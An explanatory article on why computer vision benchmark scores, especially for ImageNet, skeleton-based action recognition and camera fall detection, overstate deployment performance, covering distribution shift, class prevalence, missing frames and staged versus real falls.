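# Benchmark accuracy and deployment safety in computer vision

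## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does deployment ask?

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. Vision models are used to sort photographs by what is in them, find tumours in scans, match faces, and detect events such as a person falling. Researchers compare these models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed test set. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples that a model labels correctly.

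Most benchmarks are curated, which means that someone staged, selected or cleaned the examples. ImageNet, long the standard test of object recognition, consists of web photographs that paid annotators checked. NTU RGB+D 120 consists of human actions recorded in a laboratory. A deployed model receives whatever its camera picks up. The benchmark-to-deployment gap is the difference between a model's benchmark result and its result on the data it receives in use, on the same task and metric. The task and metric must match because many comparisons that appear to show a loss of accuracy also change the list of classes or the scoring method.

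### How a benchmark number comes about

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking of the models. Most of the work goes into building the dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes choosing the classes, collecting candidate images, and annotating them to obtain a clean dataset. Choosing the classes fixes the label space, the list of answers a model can give. For ImageNet's main task, the list has 1,000 entries.

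*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) examines how collecting and filtering the images affected their labels. ImageNet's creators searched for each class name on several search engines and labeled the results with that name, so every image returned for "whippet" was labeled "whippet". Annotators then looked at grids of these images and ticked the ones that contained a whippet. Only images with a convincing majority of ticks were included. The annotators never chose between a whippet and another breed, and they weren't told what the other 999 classes were.

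Tsipras and colleagues had people re-annotate 10,000 of the images and found that more than a fifth showed objects from at least two classes. For 650 of those 2,156 pictures, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the official label. Models scored about ten points lower on the multi-object pictures, but the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers counted the name of any object in the picture as correct. Some answers scored as errors therefore correctly name another object in the picture.

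The vote also removes pictures that people cannot agree on, which are presumably often the blurred or half-hidden ones that a camera in use regularly produces. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) give curated benchmarks as an example of selection that depends on both the image and its label. This kind of selection can create associations that don't exist in the wider population.

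Developers then split the dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set, while developers use the validation set to track its progress and keep the test set aside until the end. The version of ImageNet used for most published scores has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

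The score itself is an average. Write f(x) for the model's answer to image x, y for the correct label, and ℓ for a penalty that is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ. Over n test images,

error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

and accuracy is 1 minus the error. Every image carries the same weight, and so does every mistake.

### What a held-out test guarantees

A model's average error on the test set estimates its expected error, which is its average error over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the estimate sound: the test examples must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A distribution here is the process that produces images with their labels, which determines what appears and how often. Under these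 conditions, the estimate can be very precise. For example, a model that scores 80% on 50,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points.

A benchmark score measures in-distribution accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a low test error guarantees good performance only on new examples from the same distribution as the test set. It doesn't guarantee the same performance at another hospital, in another city or next winter. A larger test set makes the estimate for that distribution more precise, but doesn't extend the guarantee to other distributions.

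Even benchmarks do not always meet these conditions. ImageNet's builders gathered the evaluation images up to three years after the training images, then divided them at random between validation and test. Those two sets therefore match each other better than either matches the training set. Developers also reuse the same test set for years, and Castro and colleagues warn that this leaks information from the test set into the models, making reported performance unrealistic over time.

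Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the distribution a system encounters in use defines the population to which a claim about the system applies. A claim of "95% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, places and cameras it covers.

### Four ways the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later works on. The later data are then out-of-distribution, or OOD. To illustrate the several kinds of shift, suppose a garden camera's model sorts pictures into fox, cat, badger and empty.

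Suppose the owner of a garden camera that detects foxes moves house and takes the camera along. The new garden has a white wall and a street lamp, so the pictures look different, but a fox should still be labeled a fox. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the probability of each label given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives new scanners and new patient populations as examples from hospitals.

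**Changed class frequencies.** The training set had equal numbers of all four classes, but in a real garden 99 pictures in 100 are empty. The class frequencies, P(Y), change while each class looks the same as before. This is usually called label shift or prevalence shift. If developers know the new frequencies, they can correct for them by weighting each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one.

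**Changed meaning of labels.** The first owner labelled a picture "cat" even if only a tail showed at the edge, while the second labels such pictures "empty". This changes P(Y|X), so the score can drop even though the model behaves exactly as before. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except relabelling. Fall detection has the same problem. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) merged eight datasets of staged falls and annotated every video from scratch because the original datasets made different assumptions about what a fall is.

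Images in deployment can show classes that were absent from training. If a hedgehog appears and the model has no hedgehog label, every label it can assign is wrong, and it may still assign high confidence to one of them.

In practice these changes happen together. Taking the camera abroad, for example, would change the light, the mix of animals and the list of species.

### Which errors, and what they cost

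A classifier with only two classes, such as "fall" and "no fall", can err in two ways, by missing a fall or by raising a false alarm. These errors affect four metrics differently.

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects.
- Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone.
- Accuracy is the share of all examples it gets right, whichever class they belong to.
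- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so that each class counts for half however rare it is. (With more classes, it is the mean of the shares correct in each class.)

Suppose two fall detectors are tested on 1,000 clips, 100 of which show a fall. Detector A misses 50 falls and raises no false alarms. Detector B catches every fall but raises 50 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate, but A's errors would leave 50 people on the floor, while B's would lead to 50 unnecessary calls. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives the example of a cost analysis that weights a miss five times as heavily as a false alarm. With those weights, A's errors total 250 and B's total 50. If false alarms were weighted more heavily than misses, A would have the lower total.

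In general, the expected cost per clip is

(share of falls) × (1 − sensitivity) × (cost of a miss) + (share of non-falls) × (1 − specificity) × (cost of a false alarm).

If both costs are 1, this becomes the ordinary error rate. Accuracy therefore counts the two errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Its survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences found that accuracy was the most common metric for two-class models at two of them, with more than half of the papers using it.

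Errors of the same kind can also differ in seriousness. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each example by how serious an error on it would be, and finds that the weighted error is often much lower than the unweighted error because most mistakes fall on borderline cases, where they matter little.

Developers can usually trade one error for the other, sometimes with a very small change. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) tested a general-purpose AI model as the judge of short thermal-camera clips from an occupied room. At least one of them works for Senecta, which makes the prototype. Their instructions included a sentence to the effect that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. With that sentence, the model caught 4 of the 9 staged falls visible to the camera. Without it, the model caught all 9 and still raised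 no false alarms in ordinary living, but it mistook deliberate lie-downs for falls.

### One detector, two class frequencies

Suppose a fall detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table shows its results on a million clips, first when half of them contain falls, as in a typical test set, and then when one in 10,000 does.

| | Half the clips show a fall | 1 clip in 10,000 shows a fall |
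|---|---|---|
| Falls | 500,000 | 100 |
| Falls detected | 475,000 | 95 |
| Clips without a fall | 500,000 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 25,000 | 49,995 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 95% | about 0.2% |

In the second column, roughly one alarm in 530 is real. The model has the same sensitivity, specificity and 95% accuracy in both columns, but non-falls are so common in the second that false alarms from 5% of them far outnumber the real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at this frequency of falls, specificity would have to be about 99.99%. If the only choice were this detector or none, it would be worth having only if catching one fall justified about 526 false alarms.

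Accuracy is a poor guide here. A detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate on the second mix, about five points higher than the working detector. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, which reveals the problem. But the working detector's balanced accuracy is 95% in both columns, so this measure hides the large number of false alarms.

The detector's accuracy stayed level only because its sensitivity and specificity are equal. When they differ, accuracy changes with the class mix. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, then varied only how often each class appeared among the held-out images (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023). Accuracy changed by up to 18 percentage points for the networks as trained, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same. For this reason, Flores, Smith and colleagues argue that comparing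 accuracies across samples with different class frequencies is generally not meaningful (*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025).

Falls are probably rarer than one in 10,000 clips. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) estimated that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording, or one fall in 1.4 million one-minute clips. They tested 13 published algorithms for sensors worn on the body (no video) on 29 real falls. The algorithm with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity had scored 100% on both with simulated falls. On the real data, its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 97%. Only 24 of its 63 alarms were falls, even though falls were far more common in the sample than in life. The 13 algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day. Bagalà and colleagues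 suggest judging detectors by how often they raise false alarms, because a specificity of 96% sounds acceptable but can still mean two false alarms an hour.

Results from thermal cameras are similar. Junca and Junca trained two conventional detectors on laboratory falls. Both detected nearly every fall by people who were not in the training data, but they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day in a home. These rates come from one room over a few days and may not hold in other homes, but either would probably lead people to switch the device off.

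Sensitivity and specificity are not stable when the inputs change, although the worked example holds them fixed and medical statistics commonly treats them as stable properties of a test. Schneider and colleagues trained a video model on the largest of their staged datasets and tested it on footage of genuine accidents. Sensitivity fell from 91.2% to 51.1%, and specificity from 99.3% to 86.9%. If one clip in 10,000 showed a fall, one alarm in 78 would be real at the staged rates, compared with about one in 2,600 at the accident rates.

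### Three questions to keep apart

"Does the benchmark score hold up in deployment?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is how far the level of performance drops in deployment. Anyone deciding whether to use a system at all needs this number, in units that fit the use, such as missed falls and false alarms per day.

Another question is whether the model that scored best on the benchmark is still the best in deployment. Models can keep their ranking even when their accuracy drops. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by the original recipe, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. The ranking can also change. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% in-distribution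 accuracy, accuracy on these images ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so the benchmark score gave no way to choose between them.

On a benchmark, every mistake shows up because every example has a label. Deployment data have no labels, so performance is hard or even impossible to assess, as Castro and colleagues stress. When a fall detector gives a false alarm, the household hears it, but a missed fall leaves no entry in the detector's log, and people may learn of it only when someone finds the person on the floor. A large drop in accuracy that operators can see may do less harm than a smaller one they can't see, because they can respond to the visible drop by switching the system off or sending its doubtful cases to a person.

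## What happens to action recognition models outside the laboratory?

Fall detection is one use of action recognition, the task of naming what a person in a video is doing. Many action recognition models use only skeleton data, the positions of a person's joints over time, which leave out clothing, faces, furniture and lighting. Leaving these out might help the models work in new rooms, but most of their published scores come from laboratory recordings, above all from the NTU RGB+D 120 dataset and its smaller predecessor, NTU RGB+D 60.

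### The laboratory dataset and its scores

NTU RGB+D 120 contains 114,480 clips of 106 people performing 120 actions, recorded in 32 indoor camera setups. The recordings used Microsoft's Kinect v2, a depth sensor that gives the 3D positions of 25 joints per person. *SHARDeg* (Malzard, Mital et al., 2025) groups the actions into 82 everyday ones such as eating, 12 health-related ones such as staggering and falling down, and 26 that take two people, such as hugging. The participants acted on instruction, and *Quo Vadis, Skeleton Action Recognition?* (Gupta, Thatipelli et al., 2020) describes the clips as somewhat choreographed, with defined starting and ending poses.

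Researchers divide the clips in two standard ways. In the cross-subject split, a model trains on 53 of the people and is tested on the other 53. In the cross-setup split, it trains on the 16 even-numbered camera setups and is tested on the 16 odd-numbered ones. In both splits, the test clips come from the same project as the training clips, with the same kind of sensor, instructions and 120 actions. A good score therefore shows that a model can handle a new person or a new camera position in that laboratory.

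Scores on these splits are high. *Beyond benchmark accuracy* (Xia, Yongchareon and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 200 works on skeleton models, lists the best results in its comparison for NTU RGB+D 120 as 91.2% cross-subject and 92.9% cross-setup, both by a model called SHoTGCN. On the older 60-action version, more than ten models score between 93% and 95%. The differences between them are hardly larger than those between two training runs of one model.

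Some of the remaining errors come from the sensor. *Skarimva* (2026) says progress on these benchmarks has plateaued. When it tested existing models on better skeletons, computed from several cameras at once, the error rate on NTU RGB+D 60 fell by more than half. Models can therefore be expected to make more errors where the skeletons are worse, such as in someone's living room, where a system usually has a single ordinary camera.

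Accuracy also varies widely between the actions included in these averages. Gupta and colleagues tested a model called MS-G3D that scored 85.9% overall on the cross-subject test. It recognised 99.6% of the hugs but only 32.6% of the clips of someone stapling a book, because the Kinect does not capture finger movements in enough detail.

### The YouTube test of 2020

Gupta and colleagues wanted to know how well the leading models of 2020 would recognise actions that nobody had staged for a sensor. They started from Kinetics-700, a collection of more than 650,000 YouTube clips of 700 actions. The clips don't include joint positions, so the researchers estimated them with VIBE, a program that infers a 3D skeleton from ordinary video.

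The curators of Skeletics-152 then removed the classes that a skeleton model could not reasonably be expected to recognise. They removed "peeling apples" and "peeling potatoes" because only the object tells them apart, "staring" because nothing moves, and "somersaulting" because VIBE kept losing track of joints. The remaining dataset has about 125,600 clips of 152 actions. It is also a curated benchmark, although the curators selected the actions rather than staging them.

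The best model scored 57.0% on Skeletics-152, compared with about 86% for the best models on NTU RGB+D 120. Accuracy was lowest for the class "falling off chair", at 11.5%. MS-G3D recognised 98.5% of the clips labelled "falling down" in the older laboratory dataset.

Gupta and colleagues trained the models on Skeletics-152 before testing them on it. The training data included thousands of YouTube skeletons, some of them of people falling off chairs, so the 57% is an in-distribution accuracy. It shows that the YouTube data are harder for models trained on them, but not how much accuracy a model trained only in the laboratory would lose outside it. The list of actions and the source of the skeletons also changed.

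The number of classes explains little of the drop, since 152 is not many more than 120. The choice of classes does not explain all of it either, because a few actions appear in both datasets. Hugging was MS-G3D's best class on NTU RGB+D 120 but one of its five worst on Skeletics-152. People on YouTube hug in more ways than people following instructions do, and VIBE often misplaces their joints.

Two of the models were trained on laboratory clips from NTU RGB+D 120 and then on YouTube clips from Skeletics-152, which gives some evidence about transfer. Pretraining on the laboratory clips raised one model's accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered the other's by 0.6, so these models learned almost nothing from the laboratory clips that they didn't also learn from the YouTube clips.

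Gupta and colleagues also ran laboratory-trained models, without retraining, on clips of people playing charades. The players' words were not among the models' 120 answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. They instead scored how close in meaning each answer was to the true word, where 1 is a perfect match. The two models averaged 0.04 and 0.14. Models trained on Skeletics-152 did no better, at 0.08 and 0.10.

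### Where the "30–60%" loss comes from

In their survey, Xia and colleagues make the much broader claim that skeleton models exceed 93% on benchmarks such as NTU RGB+D but lose 30–60% in real-world deployment. They rank six causes by the size of the gap, with sensor noise and pose estimation errors at the top, at 46 to 60 percentage points.

That top figure comes from comparing NTU RGB+D 60 with Kinetics-Skeleton, a set of YouTube clips with 2D skeletons extracted by the pose estimation program OpenPose. *NeuroPath* (2026) gives its size as 260,232 sequences. The best models score about 93% on NTU RGB+D 60, while the survey's scores on Kinetics-Skeleton range from 33% to 47.7%. But Kinetics-Skeleton has 400 classes, compared with 60 in NTU RGB+D 60. It also includes the kinds of classes that Gupta and colleagues removed as unrecognisable from a skeleton. As with Skeletics-152, the models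 train on the YouTube data before the test.

The notes to the survey's ranking acknowledge the difference in the number of classes. Xia and colleagues reply that noise and difficulty are "inseparable in deployment", since a real system faces both. This is true of varied scenes and bad lighting, but hardly of the number of classes, because a fall detector moved from a laboratory to a bedroom does not have to recognise 340 more of them.

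The upper end of the range also mixes results from different models. The 33% belongs to ST-GCN, a 2018 model that scored 81.5% on NTU RGB+D 60, not 93%, so its difference is 48 points. The difference is 46 points for PoseC3D, the model with 47.7%, and 55 points for STF-Net, another model in the survey's tables.

The survey's evidence from "field deployments" is weaker than the phrase suggests. One of the two papers it cites, *Enhancing Skeleton-Based Action Recognition in Real-World Scenarios through Realistic Data Augmentation* (Cormier, Schmid and Beyerer, 2024), reports tests on two public datasets, UAV-Human and JHMDB. The survey first cites the two papers for a loss of 30–60%, and later for a loss of 30–40%.

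Another of the six gaps, 47 to 63 points, concerns actions absent from the training data. The survey compares ordinary models on familiar classes with models that must match an unfamiliar movement to a written description. Matching movements to descriptions is a different and harder task, so the gap does not show how much accuracy any one model loses.

The real loss may still be large, but the headline number does not show how large. A better estimate requires testing the same trained model on the original and new data, without retraining it and with the same set of labels.

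### The same actions in another laboratory

One experiment in the survey comes close to this. PKU-MMD is another dataset of people performing actions for a Kinect, with 66 participants, 51 actions and the same 25 joints. Xia and colleagues, citing Hu and colleagues, report that a model trained on NTU recordings scored 51.6% on PKU-MMD, compared with 85.1% for a model trained on PKU-MMD. The survey describes the two datasets as sharing a set of actions.

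The YouTube comparisons lack the second number, which shows how well a model can do on these clips after learning from the same source. The difference of 33.5 points is therefore the accuracy lost by training on a different source, and none of it comes from PKU-MMD being hard in general. PKU-MMD is still far from real-world conditions, because it was recorded with the same sensor as the training data and its actions are staged. A method that also learned from unlabelled PKU-MMD recordings reached 71.3%, which suggests that developers can recover part of the loss without annotating anything at the new site.

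Results for a third Kinect dataset, NW-UCLA, show the same pattern, although the survey reports them inconsistently. It gives 57% for a model trained on NTU recordings without adaptation and 96% for one trained on NW-UCLA, but lists the gap as 28 points instead of 39.

A second kind of test keeps the same clips but adds noise to the skeletons. When researchers shift the joints in NTU recordings by small random amounts, accuracy falls by 15 to 30 points, according to the survey. The people, actions and labels stay the same, so the noise alone causes the drop. The size of the drop depends on how much noise the researchers add, however, and the survey does not compare that amount with the errors of a real pose estimation program.

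Real errors also look different from random jitter. Cormier and colleagues show a program swapping the left and right legs, merging two people into one skeleton, and mistaking a backpack for a head. They imitated several such errors in the training data, which raised accuracy on UAV-Human, a dataset filmed from drones, by up to 4.63 points. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) also reports a severe loss of accuracy when the input changes from depth-sensor skeletons to pose estimates from gym videos.

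### What happens when frames go missing

Video from deployed cameras is often incomplete because networks drop frames, cheap processors skip them, and people walk behind furniture. Malzard and colleagues point to a real-time system that could process only 3 frames a second, a tenth of the Kinect's recording rate for NTU RGB+D 120. They used five skeleton models trained on the full recordings and removed up to 90% of the frames from the test clips in three ways.

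A three-second clip of 90 frames might be reduced to about nine. Uniform subsampling keeps evenly spaced frames, so the model still gets a rough outline of the whole movement. Random subsampling keeps scattered frames, with some long gaps between them. Block dropout removes one continuous stretch, as when someone passes behind a cupboard, and the model may get only the beginning and the end of the action.

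DeGCN, the most accurate of the five models, scored 87.2% on complete clips. This is lower than the best published scores partly because Malzard and colleagues used only joint positions, whereas leaderboard entries often combine several versions of a model. With 90% of the frames removed, DeGCN scored 55% under uniform subsampling, 42% under random subsampling and 16% under block dropout, a range of almost 40 points for the same number of missing frames. The largest such difference in the study was more than 40 points.

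A simple partial remedy is to fill each gap with a straight line between a joint's last known position and its next one. The table shows cross-subject accuracy after this repair, again with 90% of the frames removed.

| Model | Complete clips | Uniform | Random | One block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGCN | 87.2% | 55.7% | 38.3% | 23.0% |
| GCN-Dev-LSTM | 86.4% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 15.2% |
| FR-HEAD | 85.5% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 17.7% |
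| MS-G3D | 83.2% | 41.8% | 32.4% | 8.2% |
| LogSigRNN | 76.0% | 62.4% | 49.6% | 23.9% |

LogSigRNN has the lowest score on complete clips and the highest in all three damaged conditions. Its summary of each joint's path depends little on how often the camera sampled it. Without interpolation, DeGCN stayed ahead at every level of damage, so the ranking changes because of missing frames and interpolation together. A buyer who chose by the benchmark and ran the system at 3 frames a second with interpolation would have picked a model about 7 points worse than LogSigRNN.

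The remedy helps some models far more than others. It improved MS-G3D by more than 40 points at one level of damage, but the three models that already stretch every clip to a standard length gained less than a point on average. No model did well when a whole block was missing, because filling the gap with a straight line cannot recover the unrecorded movement.

These experiments test one fault at a time. The remaining frames still contain accurate Kinect skeletons of people following instructions, and a camera outside the laboratory would add other errors.

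### Staged falls and real accidents

The fullest test of a trained model on unstaged events is OmniFall, Schneider and colleagues' study of staged and genuine falls, which provided the sensitivity and specificity figures in the previous section. It uses ordinary video instead of skeletons. To address the label problem, about ten annotators went through every video frame by frame and marked the start and end of each action, using a single list of 16 classes.

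The list separates a fall, which is over in moments, from being fallen, in which the person remains on the ground. It also separates being fallen from lying down on purpose. Recognizing the fallen state matters medically because people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall are more likely to die within the year. It also means that a system that misses the fall can still detect the person on the floor.

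The staged videos come from eight public datasets with 101 participants in total. The largest, CMDFall, shows 50 people performing eight types of falls and twelve other activities in front of seven cameras. The real accidents come from OOPS, a collection of internet videos in which something goes wrong. Schneider and colleagues picked out the clips tagged as falls, checked them by hand and kept 818, about 2.6 hours of video.

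Schneider and colleagues used VideoMAE, a general video network already trained on internet video from Kinetics. They trained it further on CMDFall, then tested it first on CMDFall participants who were not in the training data and then on the accident clips.

| Measure | New people in CMDFall | Real accident clips |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, 16 classes | 83.3% | 16.0% |
| Sensitivity to a fall | 91.2% | 51.1% |
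| Specificity for falls | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| Sensitivity to a fallen person | 92.0% | 10.0% |
| Specificity for fallen people | 98.7% | 98.7% |

On real accidents, the model's balanced accuracy is only slightly better than the 6.25% expected from random guessing among 16 classes. It misses about half of the falls and nine in ten of the people lying on the ground afterwards, so when it misses a fall, it is unlikely to detect the person on the ground either.

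In the last row, specificity for fallen people is the same in both columns. The model has stopped recognising them, but it raises no more false alarms about them than before, so their false alarm rate does not reveal the problem. False alarms about falls do rise, from 0.7% to 13.1% of non-falls.

Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one keeps the model, labels and metrics the same, but it lacks a reference like the 85.1% for PKU-MMD. Schneider and colleagues used the accident clips only for testing, so nobody knows how well a model trained on such clips would do. Shaky cameras and people half out of the frame would make recognition harder for any model. Many clips also end early. A fall leads to a visible fallen state in all of the CMDFall videos examined, but in only 56% of the accident videos. Some of the 67-point drop in balanced accuracy is therefore due to the footage being harder rather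 than unfamiliar. Both problems are equally bad for a household that relies on the detector, but more training data of the right kind would fix only the unfamiliarity.

The other staged datasets help to separate these effects. Schneider and colleagues tested the CMDFall model on new people in six of them, and its balanced accuracy ranged from 44.2% to 65.9%, a loss of at least 17 points. These datasets also show actors falling on purpose indoors, in front of a fixed camera, so a large loss occurs even without real accidents, as it did between NTU and PKU-MMD.

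A second experiment produced a similar result with models other than VideoMAE. The models had to divide a whole video into actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if it overlapped the true action by at least half. They were scored on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct. After training on staged videos, a model that relied on the appearance of single frames scored 72.7% on staged tests and 20.3% on the accident clips. The score of a model that relied on motion fell from 69.8% to 26.4%.

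### Training on more varied falls

Because training data from a single laboratory may be too narrow, Schneider and colleagues retrained VideoMAE on all eight staged datasets together. They also generated 12,000 short videos with Wan 2.2, a program that makes video from written descriptions. Each video shows a different person and scene, and the set covers six age groups, several body types, and indoor and outdoor settings. The table gives the results on the same 818 accident clips.

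| Training data | Fall sensitivity | Fall specificity | Fallen sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDFall alone | 51.1% | 86.9% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Eight staged datasets | 77.6% | 77.6% | 33.4% | 20.5% |
| Synthetic videos | 72.0% | 84.6% | 35.0% | 20.6% |
| Staged and synthetic | 72.9% | 85.4% | 33.1% | 21.4% |

Training on the pooled staged datasets helps the model detect many more falls, but it also raises the share of non-falls that trigger an alarm from 13.1% to 22.4%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model raising alarms more often. But the model also gets better at telling falls from other events, since the mean of sensitivity and specificity rises from 69.0% to 77.6%. Training on synthetic video raises this mean to 78.3% with fewer false alarms than pooling, and combining the two raises it to 79.2%.

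If one clip in 10,000 shows a fall, as in the earlier example, about one in 2,900 of the pooled model's alarms would be real. That is slightly worse than the one in 2,600 for CMDFall alone, despite the pooled model's better sensitivity. The combined training gives about one in 2,000. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a quiet home, where few events look as much like a fall as the stumbles and jumps in accident videos do. But none of the training data in the table brings specificity near the 99.99% needed in the earlier example.

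Schneider and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the data rather than its quantity. Their evidence does not fully separate the two, since the eight datasets contain 14 hours of distinct recordings and CMDFall contains only about 7. Diversity is still the more likely explanation, because the CMDFall model did so poorly on other staged datasets.

The success of the synthetic videos also calls for some caution, because part of it may come from matching this particular test. By a measure of similarity between datasets, the synthetic videos resemble the accident clips more closely than any staged dataset does. Schneider and colleagues suggest this is because both show many outdoor scenes, which the staged datasets lack entirely. The advantage might therefore shrink in a bedroom. On OCCU, a staged dataset in which furniture partly hides the end of many falls, the model trained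 on synthetic video alone recognised none of the fallen people. In the experiment on dividing videos into actions, training on synthetic video raised the appearance-based model's score from 20.3% to 27.6% but lowered the motion-based model's score from 26.4% to 14.2%.

### Older people and real homes

Internet accident clips show real falls, but they are an unusual sample because someone was filming, something surprising happened, and someone thought it worth sharing. A care home has a fixed camera and frail residents, and a fall there may be a slow slide from the edge of a bed. A detector could perform better or worse there than on the 818 clips.

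Age is the most obvious difference. Xia and colleagues estimate that performance drops by 20 to 40 points from young to old people, but they state that no single paper has compared the two groups under controlled conditions with the same actions. The range comes from separate studies that used different datasets, so it may reflect much besides age.

*Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (2026) tests six types of models on body-worn sensor data from 14 younger people in one dataset and 13 older people in another. The type with the smallest overall gap between the groups had F1 scores between 69% and 97% for every activity in the younger group, but its scores for the older group ranged from 13% for lying to 81% for sitting. Types that scored higher on the younger group did not score correspondingly higher on the older one. The two datasets also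 differ in how people labelled the activities and in how common each activity is, and the study names both differences as likely contributors to the gap.

Synthetic video allows a more controlled comparison because researchers can change the person while keeping the list of actions fixed. Schneider and colleagues trained a model on videos of young and middle-aged adults generated with Wan 2.2, then tested it on generated videos of toddlers, children and elderly people. Its sensitivity to falls dropped markedly. This is evidence that age matters by itself, as long as the generated falls of elderly people look like real ones, which nobody has checked.

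For *SAFER-Activities*, Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) recorded 46 adults aged 18 to 58 performing falls and everyday activities, mostly in a room with eight cameras. They also filmed five people in a home, with new viewpoints, different lighting and partly hidden scenes. Models that used skeletons transferred best to the home. Adding image information to a skeleton model improved recognition in the laboratory but worsened it in the home.

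This supports the idea that models transfer to new rooms better when they use skeleton data instead of images. But the home recordings were an easier test than the accident clips in OmniFall. The home participants followed a routine similar to the laboratory one, and the same research group chose the actions, placed the cameras and wrote the labels. With only five participants, one person's unusual movements could also change the result considerably.

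Lamsal and colleagues compare six camera datasets, including their own, and none consists of unplanned falls. The closest is a dataset by Baldewijns and colleagues, in which ten people re-enact falls that happened in nursing homes, including 20 falls from wheelchairs. Re-enactment preserves the circumstances of a fall, such as where the person was and what they were doing, but the actor still knows the fall is coming.

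For unplanned falls, the closest measurements still come from Bagalà and colleagues, who used body-worn sensors. The best-balanced algorithm they tested lost 17 points of sensitivity. The loss in OmniFall was larger, at 40 points, but body-worn sensors, unlike cameras, don't need a clear view of the room.

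## How large is the gap in object recognition and deepfake detection?

The accident clips differed from the staged falls in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much each difference lowered performance. In object recognition, researchers have measured the effect of a much smaller change by rebuilding ImageNet's test set from the same source with the same procedure. Deepfake detectors face much larger changes because the people who make fakes keep changing their tools.

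### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether models that did well on ImageNet would do as well on new pictures of the same kind. They gathered photographs from Flickr, an image-hosting site that ImageNet's builders had used, taking only those uploaded around the same time as the originals. At least ten annotators judged each photograph in the same way as for ImageNet. A photograph's selection rate is the share of annotators who marked it as showing its class.

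For each of the 1,000 classes, Recht and colleagues picked ten photographs whose selection rates matched those of ImageNet's validation images. They chose the validation images for comparison because most researchers report their scores on them. They then removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When models are scored on whether their top five guesses include the right answer, the best model's drop equals about five years of progress in the field.

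Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, since a test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. The results also count against overfitting, the more worrying possibility that after almost a decade of tuning against the old test set, the models might have become good at only those images. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. They lost slightly less than the old ones, 10.7 points for the best model against 12.5 for AlexNet. The pattern was clearer on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, where the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5.

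This rules out overfitting that gets worse with each generation of models. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still affect all models equally, but they consider it more likely that the new pictures are slightly harder.

### Why the new pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs to see how much the annotators' votes mattered. One used only pictures with a selection rate of at least 70%, and the other used the ten pictures in each class that annotators selected most often. They measured an average selection rate of 71% for the original ImageNet images.

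| How the new pictures were chosen | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates matched to ImageNet | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet average accuracy on them varies by 14 points, roughly the whole range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how clear a picture had to be to be included in the test.

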